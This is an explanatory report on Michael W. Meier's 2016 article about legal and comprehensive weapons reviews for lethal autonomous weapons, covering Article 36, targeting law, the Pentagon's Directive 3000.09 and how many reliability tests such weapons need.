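# Michael W. Meier's 2016 article on weapons reviews for lethal autonomous weapons

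## The article, its author and the duty to review new weapons

"Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS): Conducting a Comprehensive Weapons Review" is a 2016 article by Michael W. Meier, then a lawyer for the US government, in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal*. It discusses how states check whether a new weapon is legal before their forces use it, and how that check should work for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Diplomats use this term for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about exactly which machines the term covers, and have argued about it in Geneva since 2014 in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

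A legal review is a lawyer's determination of whether a new weapon and a state's intended use of it comply with the law that binds that state. Most of that law is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and which American documents also call the law of war or the law of armed conflict. The "comprehensive" review in Meier's title is broader than a legal review. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the US delegation's opening statement in Geneva in April 2016, Meier (2016) proposed that states describe a process covering policy, technical and operational practice as well as law.

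A search turned up no open copy of the article's full text, so its thesis has to be inferred from Meier's statements in Geneva in 2015 and 2016 and his answers at a September 2016 round table in Sanremo, Italy, published in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017). The article probably argues that existing humanitarian law supplies the standard for lethal autonomous weapons, and that a state considering building them should apply it through testing, design checks and legal advice throughout the weapon's life, rather than rely on a single approval at the end.

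### The author and the workshop

Meier served almost 23 years as an Army judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer, and then worked in the State Department's legal office for political-military affairs from June 2009 to June 2016, according to his Just Security author page, *Michael W. Meier*. There he headed the US delegation to the CCW expert meetings on LAWS, according to *Michael W. Meier*, his contributor page on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at West Point. He returned to the Army in 2016 as senior civilian adviser on the law of war to its Judge Advocate General, the head of the Army's legal service, and stayed until 2023. His work there included reviewing proposed new weapons. So he wrote the article while his job was to explain American weapons reviews to other governments, shortly before he moved to a post where he conducted them.

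Meier wrote the article for a one-day workshop at Temple University's law school in the autumn of 2015. Duncan Hollis, the professor who hosted it, wrote in Temple Law's *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016) that it was meant to bring together people who worked on cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons, because he thought each group was talking mainly to itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes humanitarian law, co-sponsored the workshop. The Temple International & Comparative Law Journal was to print the "short (and often provocative) think-pieces" that participants had written for it. The contents page of the journal's *Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016)* (2016) lists thirteen, including Meier's and papers by Rebecca Crootof on human control, Michael Horowitz on definitions and Charles Dunlap on accountability. The page is dated 10 April 2016,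 one day before Meier gave the United States' opening statement in Geneva, but the typeset copy of Hollis's own contribution is dated September, so the finished issue may have come out some months later.

Meier published the article under his own name in an academic journal, so it presents his view and not American policy. He also read out the April statement, but that gives the government's position. His Sanremo answers mix the two, since he spoke as an Army official but without a script, and switched between "we" and "I think". A serving head of delegation is unlikely to have published views very different from what he was telling other states, but that is an inference, and the speeches cannot prove what the article argues on any particular point.

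### What Article 36 requires

In *Setting the Stage*, the essay that opens the issue, Hollis (2016) cites Meier's article in a footnote to the claim that states must legally review new weapons, including autonomous ones. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that party. Two states can therefore review the same weapon against somewhat different law.

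The words "some or all" allow a reviewer to restrict a weapon as well as ban it. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, written for the ICRC, explain that the aim is to ban weapons whose use would always be unlawful and restrict those whose use would sometimes be unlawful. At Sanremo, Major General Blaise Cathcart, then Canada's senior military lawyer, gave the example of a long-range acoustic device, which is in effect an enormous loudspeaker for hailing ships but can burst eardrums at close range. A reviewer can approve it for hailing and forbid its use as a means of force.

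According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the reviewer only has to determine whether the weapon's normal or expected use would be lawful, since soldiers can misuse almost anything.

The drafters left key terms undefined, as Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, and states and scholars have disagreed about the provision's scope ever since. Lawyers mostly take "means" to be the devices of war and "methods" to be the ways of waging it. It can also be unclear what counts as "new". Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) discusses Ukrainian troops who fitted ordinary grenades with fins and dropped them from commercial drones. Neither the drones nor the grenades were new. According to the post, the modified grenade needs a fresh review if the changes alter its mission, purpose or performance so much that it is no longer the weapon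 previously reviewed. The post adds that dropping it from the air might count as a new method even if the grenade is not a new weapon.

Article 36 also does not specify who should carry out the review. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, read the negotiating history as assigning the task to national government, at the level of a defence or foreign ministry. Buchan reads the duty more loosely and would accept a standing committee, a single official or even a field commander with a legal adviser available. Buchan concedes, however, that for AI-enabled weapons a field commander may lack both the technical knowledge and any way of reaching the people who have it.

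The provision sets out no review procedure and does not require parties to publish their reviews. According to the ICRC's commentary, it implies that parties must set up some internal process and that other parties may ask about it. In practice, outsiders can seldom tell whether a review took place or how thorough it was.

### Whether the duty binds every state

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. They have a duty to review new weapons only if that duty has another source. The source usually proposed is customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. Even a common practice does not create customary law if states follow it out of prudence.

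Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, reported that some participants in the Geneva talks thought reviews were arguably a customary obligation on all states. Lawand and colleagues had suggested the same ten years earlier, reasoning that states may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes its obligations seriously has to find out whether its weapons are legal. This is a good reason for every state to hold reviews, but it doesn't show that states regard themselves as legally bound to hold them, which customary law requires.

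Natalia Jevglevskaja looked for that evidence in a 2018 article and concluded that it did not exist. Establishing the full Article 36 duty as custom would require showing that states have an extensive and virtually uniform practice of reviewing weapons from the earliest stage of acquisition, and that they do so as a matter of law. Jevglevskaja also found too little support for a more modest rule that states must review a weapon at some point before fielding it.

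Buchan looks to treaties for evidence of a customary duty to review weapons. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could reveal a separate customary rule. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes avoided it by treating very wide participation in a treaty as itself evidence of custom, and the argument is stronger if an earlier treaty contained the same rule. Buchan identifies the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, as such a treaty. That reading seems generous, because in the passage that Lawand and colleagues reproduce, the signatories only reserved the right to come to an understanding later about future improvements in armaments and did not promise to review them.

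One of the two obstacles Buchan sees is that few states do what the treaty asks. The usual figure is fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, which Buchan takes from a 2019 article in *The Strategist*, an Australian defence publication. In 2006, Lawand and colleagues named six states that had shown the ICRC the instruments behind their reviews (Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States). France and Britain said they held reviews but did not provide the documents. The 2023 post in Articles of War gives nine examples of states with formal mechanisms, adding Canada, Denmark and Germany to the six. These counts depend on what governments disclose, so the real number may well be higher, but even 40 reviewing states would be less than a quarter of the Protocol's membership.

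The other obstacle is the conduct of the states outside the treaty, which carries special weight because no treaty obliges them to review weapons. Only two of them, Israel and the United States, are known to hold reviews, and neither accepts that it must. Israel told the Geneva meeting of April 2016, two days after Meier's opening statement, that reviews were "the best instrument" for making sure a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call them a customary duty.

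Buchan and Jevglevskaja disagree about a more modest rule, that a state must check a weapon before fielding it. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and that obligation is itself customary. Buchan deduces the rule from this general duty, since a state could hardly ensure respect for the law without such a check, while Jevglevskaja wants to see states actually following the rule as law. Both agree that it would be "fallacious" to equate the rule with Article 36, because the duty to check would arise later in a weapon's development and cover only humanitarian law. The sceptics have the stronger argument on the full Article 36 duty, mainly because few states conduct reviews, but the case for a bare check before fielding is more open.

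The American government told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a questionnaire reply quoted in Articles of War, that legal reviews are "a best practice" that customary law does not require "as such". At Sanremo, Meier said that the United States has no obligation under the Protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974. It does so under Defense Department regulations, with a lawyer in each armed service responsible for that service's weapons. The first Pentagon instruction on the subject, issued in October 1974, is almost three years older than Article 36. Sweden set up its own system also in 1974.

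Meier added that American reviews are consistent with the Protocol's requirements. That is broadly right, with at least one gap. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged in its reply to SIPRI that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new "methods of warfare", which Article 36 expressly covers. Because the American practice rests on policy, the department could also remove the duty by rewriting that policy, whereas a party to the Protocol would have to leave the treaty.

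### What counted as LAWS in April 2016

On 11 April 2016, Meier addressed the third informal CCW meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted representatives of 94 countries, up from 87 in 2014 and 90 in 2015. After two years of talks, they still had no common idea of what LAWS were. Meier complained that some delegations treated LAWS as a synonym for artificial intelligence, meaning machines capable of teaching themselves, while others defined the term so broadly that it included fairly rudimentary computer-aided weapons already in service.

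Because the talks had a mandate to consider "emerging technologies", Meier's U.S. delegation took lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to mean future weapons only. Its statement expressly excluded remotely piloted aircraft, homing munitions such as torpedoes, systems that operate in cyberspace, and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. Meier thought the talks needed a clearer shared sense of scope but not yet a formal definition.

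This is narrower than the category in the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hollis notes that this wording would appear to cover a wide range of systems, and it expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. It does not exclude weapons just because they already exist. At Sanremo five months later, Meier cited Aegis as a defensive system with humans "on the loop", meaning that they watch it and can step in, and as a sign that autonomy was already in use with some effect. The two positions are compatible, since LAWS is a label for a negotiation and the directive's term is an administrative category for deciding which projects need extra approval. Still, it is a little awkward that Aegis could illustrate the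 benefits of autonomy at Sanremo but fall outside the subject of the LAWS negotiation.

At its own expert meeting in 2014, the ICRC had used a functional definition, under which a weapon of any age was autonomous if it could independently select and attack targets. Italy's disarmament ambassador, Vinicio Mati, told the Sanremo audience that his government had in mind systems "entirely beyond human control". That definition probably excludes every weapon now in service, as the American definition did.

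Defining LAWS as only future weapons is attractive to a state with a large arsenal, because no rule about LAWS could then apply to a weapon it already owns. It also means that no weapon in the category has a combat record for a reviewer to examine. Meier's proposal for a shared guide to weapons reviews did not depend on settling this definition. The guide was to serve states developing LAWS "or any other weapon system that uses advanced technology", which would include an upgrade to Aegis as well as weapons not yet built.

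## The legal test: distinction, proportionality and the setting of use

In his Sanremo answers, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, Meier said that an American legal review addresses three questions: whether the weapon's intended use is "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", whether soldiers can control it so that it discriminates between civilian and military targets, and whether a specific treaty or other rule prohibits it. This test was not devised for autonomous weapons, and Army lawyers also use it for pistol ammunition. The U.S. Delegation (2015), which Meier led, told other governments in Geneva that the same approach "applies equally to LAWS".

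### Suffering and specific bans

The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants. An enemy may lawfully wound or kill them, so a weapon does not fail the test just because its injuries are severe. No treaty that binds the United States defines "unnecessary suffering". According to Meier, Army reviewers still rely on a guide Hays Parks drew up in the 1990s. Under that guide, a weapon is unlawful if its normal use inevitably causes injuries that governments consider disproportionate to the military need for it. The reviewer must also compare the weapon with lawful ones already in use.

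Meier's example was a new handgun the Army was buying. Its developers argued that they needed ammunition more likely to incapacitate the person it hit. Reviewers ask why the existing ammunition is inadequate, study test results on the bullet's weight, speed, penetration and damage to tissue, and weigh the injury against the need. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, objected on the same panel that this weighing makes it hard to call any pattern of wounds always unacceptable. His criticism is fair, but it applies to every weapon.

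Autonomy makes almost no difference here. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the rule concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how it came to attack that person. Both taught at the US Naval War College and wrote the article to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. Their example of an autonomous system that would fail is one carrying bombs with fragments that surgeons cannot easily find, but a piloted aircraft with the same bombs would also fail.

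Checking for a specific ban is simpler. A 1995 protocol to the CCW, for instance, outlaws lasers designed to blind people permanently, however an army uses them. Meier knew of no such rule against autonomy. Whether a weapon is banned also depends on which treaties a state has joined. The United States keeps cluster munitions because it stayed out of the treaty that bans them. Meier argued that the states that joined had made a political decision, not a finding that the weapons were inherently indiscriminate. An autonomous aircraft that dropped cluster bombs could therefore pass a US legal review but fail one in a country that had joined the treaty.

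Opponents of autonomous weapons have proposed the Martens Clause as a general rule that might ban them. Under the clause, which dates from 1899, people in situations that treaties don't cover remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has argued that machines without compassion violate the first and that widespread moral discomfort shows a conflict with the second. The U.S. Delegation accepted that the clause was relevant to the moral debate but denied that it prohibits any particular weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher treat it as a failsafe for gaps in the law and see few gaps left. The clause seems a better argument for negotiating a new treaty than for rejecting a weapon under existing ones, since a reviewer would have to decide whose conscience counts.

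### Discrimination and the planned use

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns discrimination. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI that the reviewer has to decide whether a weapon is "inherently indiscriminate". Very few weapons are. Blaise Cathcart, the Canadian military lawyer on Meier's panel, found it hard to think of any weapon designed to be indiscriminate, except possibly the German V-1 and V-2 of the Second World War. Moyes replied that a weapon nobody can direct at a target is easy to rule out, but that a "very large grey area" lies between such a weapon and a highly accurate one. An autonomous weapon would probably fall in that area.

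If the weapon passes, the reviewer considers whether the law restricts the use of that type of weapon. Mines, for example, are legal for the United States but subject to special rules that protect civilians. The reviewer then compares any restrictions with the military's plan for using the weapon, called the concept of employment. The Navy requires a memorandum that describes "exactly how the system will be used" and compares the system's accuracy with that of similar weapons that have already had a legal review.

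This extra step applies only where the law contains restrictions specific to that type of weapon, and Meier told the Sanremo audience that humanitarian law does not specifically restrict autonomy. A reviewer of an autonomous gun might therefore have no specific restriction to check the plan against. The general rules on targeting would still bind whoever used the gun, but those rules apply to every weapon. The reviewing lawyer can recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement, and Meier said that American reviewers consider whether a lawful weapon needs such measures. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, however, the lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone.

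### Reviewing a weapon and judging an attack

In Meier's view, the reviewer determines whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in its intended role, but does not have to foresee every possible misuse. The commander on the scene applies the law of targeting to each attack. That law includes distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The U.S. Department of Defense justifies this division on the practical ground that it may be impossible to say whether an attack respects distinction without the facts of a particular operation.

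A rifle is lawful, even though a soldier can use it to murder a prisoner. Schmitt and Thurnher add the less obvious example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing them at cities was illegal because they were too inaccurate to hit a military target there reliably. But Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was not unlawful.

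The two authors apply the same reasoning to autonomy. They conclude that a machine that cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all could still be lawful if its users employed it only where there were no civilians, for instance against tanks in remote desert or from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Its users must be able to confine it to that area, and arguably to a limited period, since few places stay empty of civilians for long. An autonomous weapon intended to attack people in cities would be unlawful from the start unless it could distinguish civilians there.

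Meier drew the same contrast at Sanremo, where he said the task is "significantly harder" in cities than in a desert with "no civilians". Asked whether reviews under current technology would ban fully autonomous systems, he conceded that the technology might not meet the law's requirements in some circumstances, such as when forces use certain systems to attack rather than to defend. He named no system, but his answer fits the policy his delegation had described in Geneva a year earlier. Without special approval, American forces could use lethal autonomous weapons only under human supervision, to defend installations and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and never to select people as targets.

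### A worked example

An example invented for this report shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a munition searches an area for tanks and attacks everything it identifies as one. It correctly identifies 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If there are *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles in the area, the civilian share of its expected targets is 0.01*C* / (0.01*C* + 0.99*T*).

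| Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Expected tanks attacked | Expected civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The munition is equally accurate in every row. With 10 civilian vehicles nearby, about 1% of its expected targets are civilian, but with 1,000 the share is about half. If the tanks have driven away before it arrives, every target is civilian. To bring the share back to 1% among 1,000 civilian vehicles, engineers would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

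A reviewer who asked only whether this munition was inherently indiscriminate would have to approve it, because it works well in the first row. The law also sets no percentage at which it becomes unacceptable. It would be more useful for the reviewer to limit where forces may release it, based on how much civilian traffic they should expect. The example may also overstate the weapon's accuracy, because it assumes that the error rates stay the same everywhere, and a real sensor might do worse among farm machinery or burning trucks.

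Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that the munition's software could calculate how likely an object is to be a lawful target and hold fire below a threshold, which a commander might adjust before launch. With a higher threshold, the munition would normally hit fewer civilian vehicles but also miss more tanks. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the acceptable level of doubt depends on the battle.

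### Whether autonomy already improves compliance

Meier also argued that autonomy can help armies obey the law. He cited homing munitions, which steer themselves towards a target and let the user strike military objectives with "greater discrimination" and less incidental harm. The U.S. Delegation had similarly said in 2015 that weapons had grown more precise and that LAWS might continue the trend.

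This is good evidence that automatic guidance improves aim, but much weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. With the typical "fire and forget" missile that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, the pilot identifies the target and the missile only has to reach it. Meier's delegation excluded homing munitions from its description of LAWS for the Geneva talks, so he could hardly use those munitions' record to show how LAWS would perform.

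Schmitt and Thurnher make a better argument, using two cases of human error to show that human eyes and judgment do not guarantee distinction. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher are right, although the *Vincennes* computers had only measured an aircraft's altitude, which is far easier than recognising who is aboard.

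The same authors point out that the law already requires an attacker to compare the available means and choose the one likely to harm civilians least, provided that it is feasible to use and would achieve the same military result. A commander could therefore not send an autonomous weapon where a piloted aircraft would do the job as well, with less danger to civilians and no significant risk to the pilot. If the autonomous weapon were the less dangerous to civilians, the rule would favour using it.

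### When the machine applies the rules

Separating weapons review from use works for a rifle because the soldier who fires it also applies the law of targeting. When a munition selects its own targets, part of that work takes place in software that engineers may have written years before. For this reason, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in their SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, call the strict separation of review and use "questionable" for autonomous weapons. They recommend that reviewers also consider the targeting rules, since design choices largely determine whether a user can obey them. They report that the Netherlands considers those rules relevant to a review, while the United States does not treat them as decisive.

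How a reviewer should do this depends on whether the law allows a machine to apply distinction and proportionality, which is unsettled. If it does, the reviewer has to assess how well the machine applies them. If only people may apply them, the reviewer has to assess whether the design helps or hinders the person in charge. Meier did not choose between these approaches at Sanremo. He left the law of targeting to the commander, but he also wanted realistic testing before use to ensure that autonomous weapons "comply with IHL". Such tests would be of little use if they ignored distinction.

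The disagreement over distinction is smaller than it first appears. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend the division, accept that a weapon intended for cities must be able to recognise civilians there, and a reviewer cannot confirm that without examining how the weapon selects targets. Cathcart likewise called indiscriminate effects mainly a matter of targeting, but "not completely separate" from the review. The remaining difficulty is technical, and it is greater for people than for tanks. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts doubt that any set of measurements can reliably distinguish between a civilian, a civilian who has joined the fighting, an active soldier and a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

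Proportionality is the hardest part of the test. Software could probably estimate the civilian harm, because American forces already do so with a procedure that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Military advantage is harder to program, because it changes during the battle. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians yields more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops likewise yields more advantage than destroying one far behind the front. Someone reviewing the weapon years earlier cannot know in which of these situations it will be used.

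Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that a person set a ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target. They suggested that a ceiling of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank would not justify harming even one civilian, the commander should not use the weapon. In a more advanced system, the commander might change the ceiling by remote control during the mission. They thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage on their own.

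Schmitt and Thurnher would generally keep proportionality out of the legal review, which leaves a gap when a weapon's ceiling on civilian harm is fixed during development, long before a commander is on the scene. They make an exception for a weapon whose use inevitably and predictably harms civilians, such as malware written for one particular attack. A fixed ceiling seems to deserve similar treatment, because it applies wherever the weapon is used. The reviewer cannot say whether one civilian per tank will be acceptable in a battle nobody has planned yet, but can find out what the ceiling is and whether a commander can change it, and can reject one that would be excessive in the kind of fighting the military wants the weapon for.

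The best reply on Meier's behalf is that limits on place, time and target type leave the judgment with the commander. An officer who releases the munition for one hour over a known stretch of desert, against tanks only, can weigh the probable harm and advantage of the whole operation before launch. Boulanin and colleagues describe sceptics who think that machines may never make proportionality assessments, but even these sceptics accept that the user can make one before the attack. Long-range missiles already require a similar judgment in advance, since they may fly for a long time after the decision to fire.

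A commander's judgment about proportionality goes out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the longer a weapon operates after a person last programmed it, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes, because civilians change their routines and the battle moves on. Jamming or deep water can cut off communication, making launch the last chance to adjust the weapon. A commander who sets tight limits on a munition decides whether its attacks are proportionate, but if the same munition spent a week over a city, it would be hard to believe that anyone had made that decision.

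Commanders can set sensible limits only if they know what the weapon does badly. Buchan therefore regards the legal review as a "dyadic process" that should also help inform commanders how to use a complex technology lawfully. Meier described a similar practice, in which reviewers recommend restrictions and procedures even for weapons they approve. But Buchan also notes that developers cannot always explain why systems built on neural networks act as they do. Without that explanation, a reviewer may not know which restrictions to recommend.

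## Testing, reliability and human judgment

Engineers, testers and trainers have to supply evidence that a lawyer cannot get from a treaty, such as how often a sensor mistakes a truck for a tank or whether a tired operator will know how to stop the weapon. Meier's comprehensive review therefore covers the law as well as whether the weapon works reliably, whether its users understand it and whether senior officials are prepared to approve it.

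In the Sanremo answers published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, Meier called the American process "holistic". He reasoned that lawyers would do their clients a disservice if they declared a weapon unlawful after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. When asked whether he knew of any weapon that the government had modified or abandoned because of a review, he described the process but named no weapon. There would be few refusals to cite whether the process fixed problems early or seldom found any.

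### Five phases and two senior reviews

American procurement divides a weapon's life into five phases. Officials first establish what the military needs and compare ways of meeting that need. Engineers then develop the main technologies until the remaining risk seems acceptable. In the third phase, they complete the design and prepare to manufacture it. In the fourth, manufacturers produce the weapon and the military fields it. The fifth covers its operation and support. Meier said safety is a concern in every phase. Boards of experts also check weapons with critical safety functions against government and industry standards.

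The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 adds two approvals for certain autonomous weapons. Meier was describing the original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which required approval from the under secretaries responsible for policy and for acquisition and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. All three had to approve the weapon before "formal development", which begins around the end of the second phase, and again before fielding.

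| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Equipment, procedures and training have shown that they can do so |
| Length of attacks | The weapon will finish within the time its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
| Safeguards | The design includes safety features, protection against tampering and information security | Engineers have put sufficient safeguards in place |
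| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Testers have assessed performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand and show the weapon's status |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The testing includes verification, in which engineers check that they have built the system to its specification, and validation, in which they check that a system built that way does what its users need. A targeting program can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its specification left out ambulances.

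Meier said that testers would have to answer the questions about reliability before a lawyer "could conduct your legal review". Those answers are available only at the second stage of review. At the first, preliminary stage, the lawyer has a design, a description of the intended use and a plan for tests not yet run. A preliminary review can stop a project whose purpose is illegal, but it cannot establish whether the software recognises civilians.

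Supervised defensive systems and semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets are selected by an operator, are exempt from the senior reviews. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected target under the current definitions. A munition that attacks any tank it finds in an area, like the one in the earlier example, would therefore need both approvals, though a similar munition launched at one known column might need neither. Breaking Defense reports that the first review also doesn't cover early laboratory and prototype work, so engineers can build and test a good deal before senior officials review the project.

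It is hard to judge how well the process works because the checklist is public but there is no public example of its use. Lawfare quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons.

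### The 2023 revision and the text now in force

The Pentagon replaced the original directive with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. An official quoted in a Department of Defense news article called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who had written on definitions in the same issue of the Temple journal as Meier, was by then a Pentagon official. He had told Breaking Defense (2023) the previous May that the directive's basic approach "remains sound". The new version kept the two-stage review and the standard of appropriate human judgment, but several changes are relevant to what Meier had described.

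Officials must now check that a weapon will keep its attacks within a geographic area as well as a period of time, and that its design and planned use take account of risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The monitoring requirement partly addresses Richard Moyes's earlier criticism at Sanremo that reviews test "abstract legality" and are poorly suited to detecting patterns of harm that emerge over years of use. The revision also applies the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, and exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attack by other machines or munitions.

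In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will perform.

The change to the waiver is more troubling. Under both versions of the directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver, but the Department of Defense dropped that exclusion in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the waiver and calls the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because another paragraph, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires the armed services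 to conduct legal reviews of weapons they acquire. The preliminary review has no such protection, so a rushed project could lose the early legal check that Meier thought would save money later.

The 2023 version of the directive is the latest whose contents are known, but it may not have been the one in force in late 2026. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

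The same memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon asking how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops and questioning whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. His worry is reasonable, since the realistic tests that Meier thought most important are slow. But the memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing, and the order to update the directive does not itself remove any check.

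### Ten thousand tests or ten million

At Sanremo, someone asked Meier how a reviewer can assess a weapon when nobody knows what it will encounter. He called this "a valid concern and a struggle". He said testers try a rifle such as the M16 a certain number of times, but with a computerised autonomous weapon, "do you do 10 thousand or 10 million tests?" He said engineers were working on the problem.

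A calculation, which is this report's and not Meier's, gives part of an answer. Suppose that the weapon has the same probability *p* of attacking something it should not in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no failures, they can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*.

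| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | about 1 in 3.3 million | 0.03 |

After ten thousand trials without a failure, testers still cannot rule out a rate of about 30 wrong attacks per 100,000 uses, though the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 2,100.

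The number of tests needed therefore depends on how often the weapon will make decisions and how many mistakes its users will accept. Ten thousand tests might be plenty for a munition that the navy fires at warships a few times a year, but would be far too few for a weapon that examines every vehicle in a city. Neither the law nor the directive sets a number, though in 2023 the Department of Defense made its research chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

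Ten million physical trials are hardly practical. At one a minute, day and night, ten thousand would take a week and ten million would take 19 years. Testers could run ten million in a simulator, but the bound would then apply to the simulated world, and they would still need field trials to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

Ten thousand trials also may not provide ten thousand independent pieces of evidence, because a fixed program will normally respond the same way to exactly the same image. If testers ran 50 trials in each of 200 settings and the weapon always behaved the same way within a setting, they would have only 200 independent results. The upper bound would then be 1.5%, or about 1 in 67, instead of 1 in 3,300.

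### Conditions outside the tests

The bound also holds only if the mix of conditions in war is the same as in the tests. A weapon that never errs in clear air but attacks the wrong vehicle half the time in thick smoke could pass ten million tests in clear air. If one vehicle in twenty on the battlefield were in thick smoke, the weapon would make a mistake in one encounter out of 40, about 80,000 times the bound.

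In the White House memorandum, reliability is the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can measure reliability by counting trials without failure. They can learn something about robustness by varying the weather, terrain and targets, but they can't put a statistical bound on the risk of failure in conditions they never thought of.

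An enemy makes this much worse by choosing the conditions. Smoke drifts over a battlefield more or less by chance, but a soldier who discovers that a certain pattern of paint makes a tank look like a bus to the weapon will paint every tank that way. A flaw that appeared once in a million random trials could then appear in every attack. Making buses look like tanks would cause the weapon to attack civilians. Gallego had a similar fear when he warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents that led American forces to lose the use of bases abroad.

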